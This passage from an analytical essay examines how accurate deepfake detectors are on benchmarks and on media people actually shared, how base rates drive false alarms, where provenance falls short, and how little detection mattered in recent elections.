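| Tasnim and colleagues | 96.0% | 92.6% | 85.1% | 98.0% |

The last column suggests that the collapse the benchmark's makers predicted is not the only problem. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic one. A detector that couldn't recognise the new generators at all should score near 50%. FrqNet's 3.6% means that it rated the ImageNet photograph as more likely to be AI-generated in about 96 of every 100 pairs. Its scores must have reflected a strong difference between the two collections,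 but in the wrong direction.

The difference might be in resolution, compression or file format, which would have little to do with whether a picture is authentic. If so, these detectors would do better on comparable photographs than their low scores indicate, and the new detector's 98% could be too high for the same reason. Tasnim and colleagues acknowledge that the authentic images they added may not capture real-world variety. A fairer test would use recent photographs processed in the same way as the AI-generated images.

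Tasnim and colleagues also varied the training data. The new detector scored 66% on the MNW mix when trained on images from a single GAN, and 74% when trained on images from five diffusion models. Combining the two raised the score to 85%, but adding a third collection lowered it to about 78%. These results partly support the claim by Roca and colleagues that good detection depends on training with a diverse range of generators, though more data doesn't always help. If Tasnim and colleagues chose the best combination because of its score on this test, the 85% overstates the detector's accuracy somewhat. When they blurred and compressed the images, accuracy fell to 67%.

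The July 2025 paper on the benchmark gives no scores. *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection*, a peer-reviewed version by Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, appeared in IEEE Intelligent Systems in March 2026, and its abstract doesn't report any either. A result for the lab's own detector would be especially welcome.

### The risk of training on the test

Anyone can download the benchmark, including companies that build detectors. The licence permits evaluation only and forbids training and commercial use, but the benchmark's makers admit that they can't stop people from ignoring these terms. They therefore advise organisations buying a detector not to judge commercial products by their benchmark scores. This is sensible, because a vendor that had trained on the files would look better than an honest competitor, and customers couldn't easily tell. Some people may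 also break the rule without knowing it, because *Detecting Deepfakes* (Kertai, 2026) recommends the collection for researchers who "train detection tools".

Roca and colleagues kept the set small partly to make it less useful for training. That probably works for video, which has ten clips per generator, but it protects the images only weakly. One version of Tasnim and colleagues' detector was trained on only about 4,000 images and was still 90% accurate on a separate test with 20 generation methods. The best version, trained on 19,000 images, reached 93%. A developer could easily get enough training data by combining the benchmark's images with authentic photographs.

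The regular updates are a better defence. A detector can't have trained on images that didn't exist when its developers finished it, so tests are most trustworthy soon after an update. A much lower detection rate on the new images than on the old ones would suggest that the detector had trained on the old files or generalises poorly.

Buyers who follow the advice need another test, and the British government is working on one. On 5 February 2026, it announced an evaluation framework for detectors in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, with Microsoft among the companies involved. The framework will test detectors against threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. The government had also just funded a four-day Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Microsoft hosted. More than 350 participants worked with real, fake and partly manipulated media in scenarios that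 included election security. A follow-up later that month, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, says the framework's results will set standards for industry once the work is complete. Neither announcement mentions the MNW benchmark or the AI for Good Lab.

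## How accurate detectors are in use, and what that means for public trust

In the quiz paper, Roca and colleagues reported that the lab's detector was over 95% accurate on both real and AI-generated images, so it wasn't simply labeling nearly everything fake. It was also about equally accurate whatever the image's subject. But Roca and colleagues don't describe the detector's design or training data, or say whether it was trained on images from the generators in the test. The lab hasn't released the detector, so outsiders can't check the figure.

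Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) give a similar figure in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report whose 12 authors include Roca and Lavista Ferres. Based on the lab's analyses of proprietary image and video detectors, they "speculate" that accuracy could be around 95% when the generator is known and nobody has altered the file to fool the detector. A propagandist can make sure neither condition holds by using a new generator and then altering its output. Young and colleagues offer no figure for audio, which they call a difficult problem.

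The report's two lower figures come from outside research. The first is a precision below 70% for off-the-shelf image detectors on challenging test sets. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 95% accuracy, and it doesn't describe free tools in general. The second concerns deliberate attacks. When some detectors were set to keep false alarms low, these attacks often cut the share of deepfakes they caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%.

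Microsoft's own experiments were more encouraging. Attackers who could see only a detector's answers succeeded 41% of the time, but only 2% after the developers trained it on adversarial images. A different kind of attack might still work, and Young and colleagues expect this protection to stop only the less sophisticated attackers. They don't identify the detector or its test data, but they cite two October 2025 papers by the lab, one on video detection and one on attacks, that may give more detail.

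### Tests on media that people shared

GeekWire reported that Etzioni claimed 90% accuracy for TrueMedia's tool across images, video and audio. TrueMedia's researchers later created a much harder test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, from suspicious files. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. A team of seven labelled the files by tracing original sources, consulting fact-checks and looking for signs of manipulation.

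The researchers ran nine open-source detectors on the collection. In relative terms, average AUC was 50% lower than on older test sets for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images, which left most of the detectors close to guessing. The AUC of one image detector, NPR, fell from 0.98 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Commercial detectors did better: the best were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labellers sometimes relied partly on commercial detectors to decide whether a clip was fake. The vendors included several TrueMedia partners but not Microsoft. None of the detectors reached Etzioni's 90%, but this doesn't quite refute him, because TrueMedia combined several detectors, and a combination can be more accurate than any single detector in it.

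Some of the weaknesses would be easy to exploit in an election. Even after the researchers retrained the audio detectors on part of the collection, background music lowered their accuracy by about 18% and made them miss many more fakes. Text over an image lowered the accuracy of retrained image detectors by 9%. A propagandist can add music or text in a minute, and many people also add them for honest reasons.

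In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos, mostly from the United States, that had circulated on social media since 2018. No academic or government detector had an AUC above 75%. However, the items labeled "fake" also included material such as Photoshop edits, memes and cartoons, which some of the detectors weren't built to detect.

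The commercial results are harder to interpret because most of the files were fake. Calling every image fake would have been right 86% of the time. The table compares commercial tools with this strategy and adds a more recent test, *VendorBench-100*, for which Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) chose 100 images they expected to be difficult.

| Test | Accuracy of commercial tools | Accuracy of always answering "fake" |
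|---|---|---|
| *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, images | 82% (best tool) | 63% |
| Lin and colleagues, images | 49% to 94% | 86% |
| Lin and colleagues, videos | 45% to 77% | 82% |
| Deshmukh and colleagues, images | 41% to 96% | 79% |

All three commercial video tools that Lin and colleagues tested were less accurate than always answering "fake" would have been. As with the quiz's players, this alone doesn't prove them useless. The least accurate, from Hive, missed about two thirds of the fake videos but, going by the published percentages, raised only about three false alarms on 32 authentic ones. These figures contradict Lin and colleagues' description of the tool as prone to flagging real videos.

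The accuracy of Hive's image detector also depended heavily on the test. It was 84% accurate on the political images and 45% accurate on Deshmukh and colleagues' set, where it missed 70% of the fakes and raised no false alarms. Its AUC on that set was 90%, so it ranked the images well, but its default threshold was too high for them. A customer could lower the threshold, but would need a good sample of labelled files to know how far. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the detector rarely raises them, because the set has only 21 authentic images. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of authentic images would make no errors on 21 of them about one time in nine.

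### When there is no reliable answer

These accuracy figures also leave out many of the hardest files. TrueMedia's researchers excluded media they couldn't label, and when a detector failed to process a file, they left that file out of the detector's score. Lin and colleagues dropped items whose authenticity was too hard to determine.

The human rights group WITNESS reports in *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* that its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force could not reach a reliable result in 36% of the cases it analysed, for reasons such as poor media quality and unrepresentative training data. The Force prefers difficult cases, but its specialists also have better tools than most newsrooms.

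anlen and Wojciak (2025), in *TRIED*, describe some of these cases. Detectors could do little with a blurry video that purported to show the Philippine president snorting cocaine. Loud music obscured the traces they needed in a recording attributed to Georgia's president. In a recording of radio traffic from Sudan's civil war, the sound itself differed too much from the speech in the training data.

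WITNESS drew on such cases for TRIED, a checklist with six criteria: how well a detector works on real files, whether it explains its results, whether the intended users can afford and operate it, whether it works fairly across languages and skin tones, whether someone keeps it up to date, and how well it fits into the rest of a fact-checker's work. TRIED produces no score, so buyers can't use it to rank products. It is more useful as a list of questions for vendors. The lab's 95% figure covers only part of the first criterion.

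### Why a 95% accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Even a detector that really was 95% accurate could raise mostly false alarms if few of the items it checked were fake. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on both fake and authentic items, and a platform uses it to check 1,000 posts, 50 of them fake. On average, it correctly flags 47.5 fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the 950 authentic posts, which is also 47.5, so half of its alarms are false. If only 10 posts are fake, it averages 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so about five in six alarms are false.

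In general, if a share π of the items is fake, the detector catches a share s of the fakes, and it wrongly flags a share f of the authentic items, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

When fakes are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates. If 10 of 1,000 posts are fake, the detector would have to cut the share of authentic posts it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.1% for nine in ten of its alarms to be correct. None of the tests above has enough authentic files to show that a detector's error rate is that low.

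A fact-checker can rely more on the detector's alarms, because people have already picked out the items that look suspicious. About 63% of the images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* were fake. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 599 correct alarms and 19 false ones per 1,000 images, so about 3% of its alarms would be false.

However, its "authentic" verdicts become less reliable. On the platform with 10 fakes, an item the detector passes is almost certainly authentic, but that was also true before the check. For the fact-checker, about 8% of the images the detector passes are fake. Suspicious items are also harder to classify than average, so the 95% may not hold. The best commercial image detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* raised very few false alarms but missed 29% of the fakes. About a third of the images it passed were fake, so a newsroom that treated a pass as proof of authenticity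 would often be wrong.

### The cost of being trusted

Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust detectors more as the tools improve, so the remaining errors do more damage. They worry most about missed fakes, because a fake that a respected detector has passed is more convincing than one that nobody has checked.

The paradox is real, but it doesn't mean that better detectors do more harm overall. If accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, errors fall from 200 to 50 per 1,000 items, so each error would have to do more than four times as much damage for the total to rise. That seems unlikely for ordinary errors, but more plausible when a propagandist can test fakes until one passes, because the detector then misses the item that was meant to do damage.

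For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting how many files each can submit, and showing them a verdict without a confidence score. TrueMedia did nearly the opposite in September 2024, when it gave the public a tool that reported probabilities. The advice conflicts with parts of TRIED, since the journalists who most need help may not be among a company's partners, and a verdict alone doesn't show how uncertain it is. anlen and Wojciak acknowledge that too much detail helps attackers, and they report that fact-checkers find confidence scores confusing. They prefer detectors that show which part of a file looks altered and warn about poor quality or an unfamiliar language. This seems the better compromise for journalists, although even that much explanation would help an attacker a little.

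### Provenance first

The report's main recommendation is to rely on provenance where possible and use detectors as a supplement. Young and colleagues argue that signing the original is the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake. They see detection as a last resort for files without usable provenance and the main defence against people who run open-source or custom generators and add no marks.

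But they also found that provenance often gives no firm answer. They considered a file that its maker had signed online in a secure system, with an invisible watermark and a fingerprint as backups, and listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might find after various errors and attacks. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those depended on recovering a signed record that exactly matched the file, either from the file itself or through its watermark. Because these figures count possible outcomes rather than files, they don't show how often provenance works in practice. An offline camera without secure hardware can't produce a high-confidence record.

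Attackers can also use the signals to make real images look fake and generated ones look real. To discredit an authentic photograph of a candidate, someone could use an AI tool to change an unimportant detail. The tool would correctly record that AI had modified the image, and a website that showed only an "AI" label would make the whole photograph look fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing where the edit was and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. In the reverse attack, someone removes the marks from a generated image and signs it as a camera photograph with a stolen certificate. Checkers will accept the image until somebody reports the theft.

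Microsoft's report summary, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, warns that visible labels may discourage people from consulting the signed record. If signatures become common, people may distrust unsigned footage, including videos of abuses that witnesses filmed on cameras that couldn't sign them.

### What detection could have changed in elections

Microsoft's analysts saw little sign in 2024 that deepfakes of candidates were working. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Clint Watts, who runs MTAC, told a September conference that audiences had been "remarkably brilliant" at detecting deepfakes when in crowds. Watts added that people were more easily fooled when alone, that small edits to video worked better than fully generated footage, and that audio was the most effective medium. An August MTAC report, quoted by the Atlantic Council (2024), found that many foreign actors had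 gone back to simple edits, misleading descriptions and false use of trusted logos.

Both assessments came before the US vote, and neither measured how people voted. Afterwards, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the feared wave of deceptive deepfakes had not really materialised. The best-known American case, the faked Biden robocall, was the work of a Democratic consultant who said he wanted to warn people about AI.

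The R Street Institute, a US think tank, attributes AI's small effect to public awareness, "effective detection" and Donald Trump's clear victory. Raza (2026) disagrees in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, pointing out that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the known fakes, and that investigative reporting and a subpoena led to the source of the robocall. Platforms' transparency reports don't show that the platforms used detectors widely enough to deter anyone, and nobody has produced a list of dangerous fakes that detectors stopped.

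This is a good reason not to credit detectors with protecting the elections, but it doesn't prove that they had no effect. Platforms have little reason to publish what they block, and a propagandist who gives up on deepfakes leaves no record. Still, Watts's explanation, that the fakes weren't very convincing to crowds, doesn't depend on detectors having worked.

Raza argues more broadly that researchers built detectors for the wrong threat. Of 389 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 that addressed a particular threat, 71% dealt with faked video of public figures, but harm grew fastest from sexual images of private individuals and scams using cloned voices. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

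Raza concedes that a later election could be different, and argues about where to put additional effort without calling for an end to political work. The argument also applies less to audio. Raza considers a recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka, released just before the 2023 election, the closest case to a counterexample. The detection models that Smith described to the Senate in 2024 were for images and video, so they would not have covered that recording.

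Detectors are also of little use when a campaign openly uses AI. US campaigns used AI in their advertising for the 2026 midterms, and correctly flagging such an advertisement doesn't show voters whether its message is misleading.

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a real video of his own speech as a deepfake. WITNESS's experts concluded that the video was authentic, but anlen and Wojciak say it was hard to supply evidence, because showing that nobody has manipulated a file is harder than finding signs that somebody has.

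Public detectors can make this worse. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of authentic videos, and their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will flag any given authentic video. A politician who wants to dismiss the video as fake needs only one such result. Real detectors share some errors, so the true chance is probably lower. But anlen and Wojciak report that online detectors wrongly flagged a video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar.

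Detection is still useful to journalists, who need evidence they can publish even when they already suspect a fake. In Mexico, reporters ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting answers, and one detector flagged the original. Specialists at WITNESS, who had better tools, established which image was the deepfake. Raza also notes that investigators sometimes used detectors to confirm what people had already found.

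People can also share a verified debunking in private chats, where Watts thought they were most easily fooled, but it has to arrive in time. The Šimečka recording appeared during Slovakia's pre-election media silence, when even a prompt and correct verdict would have been hard to get to voters.
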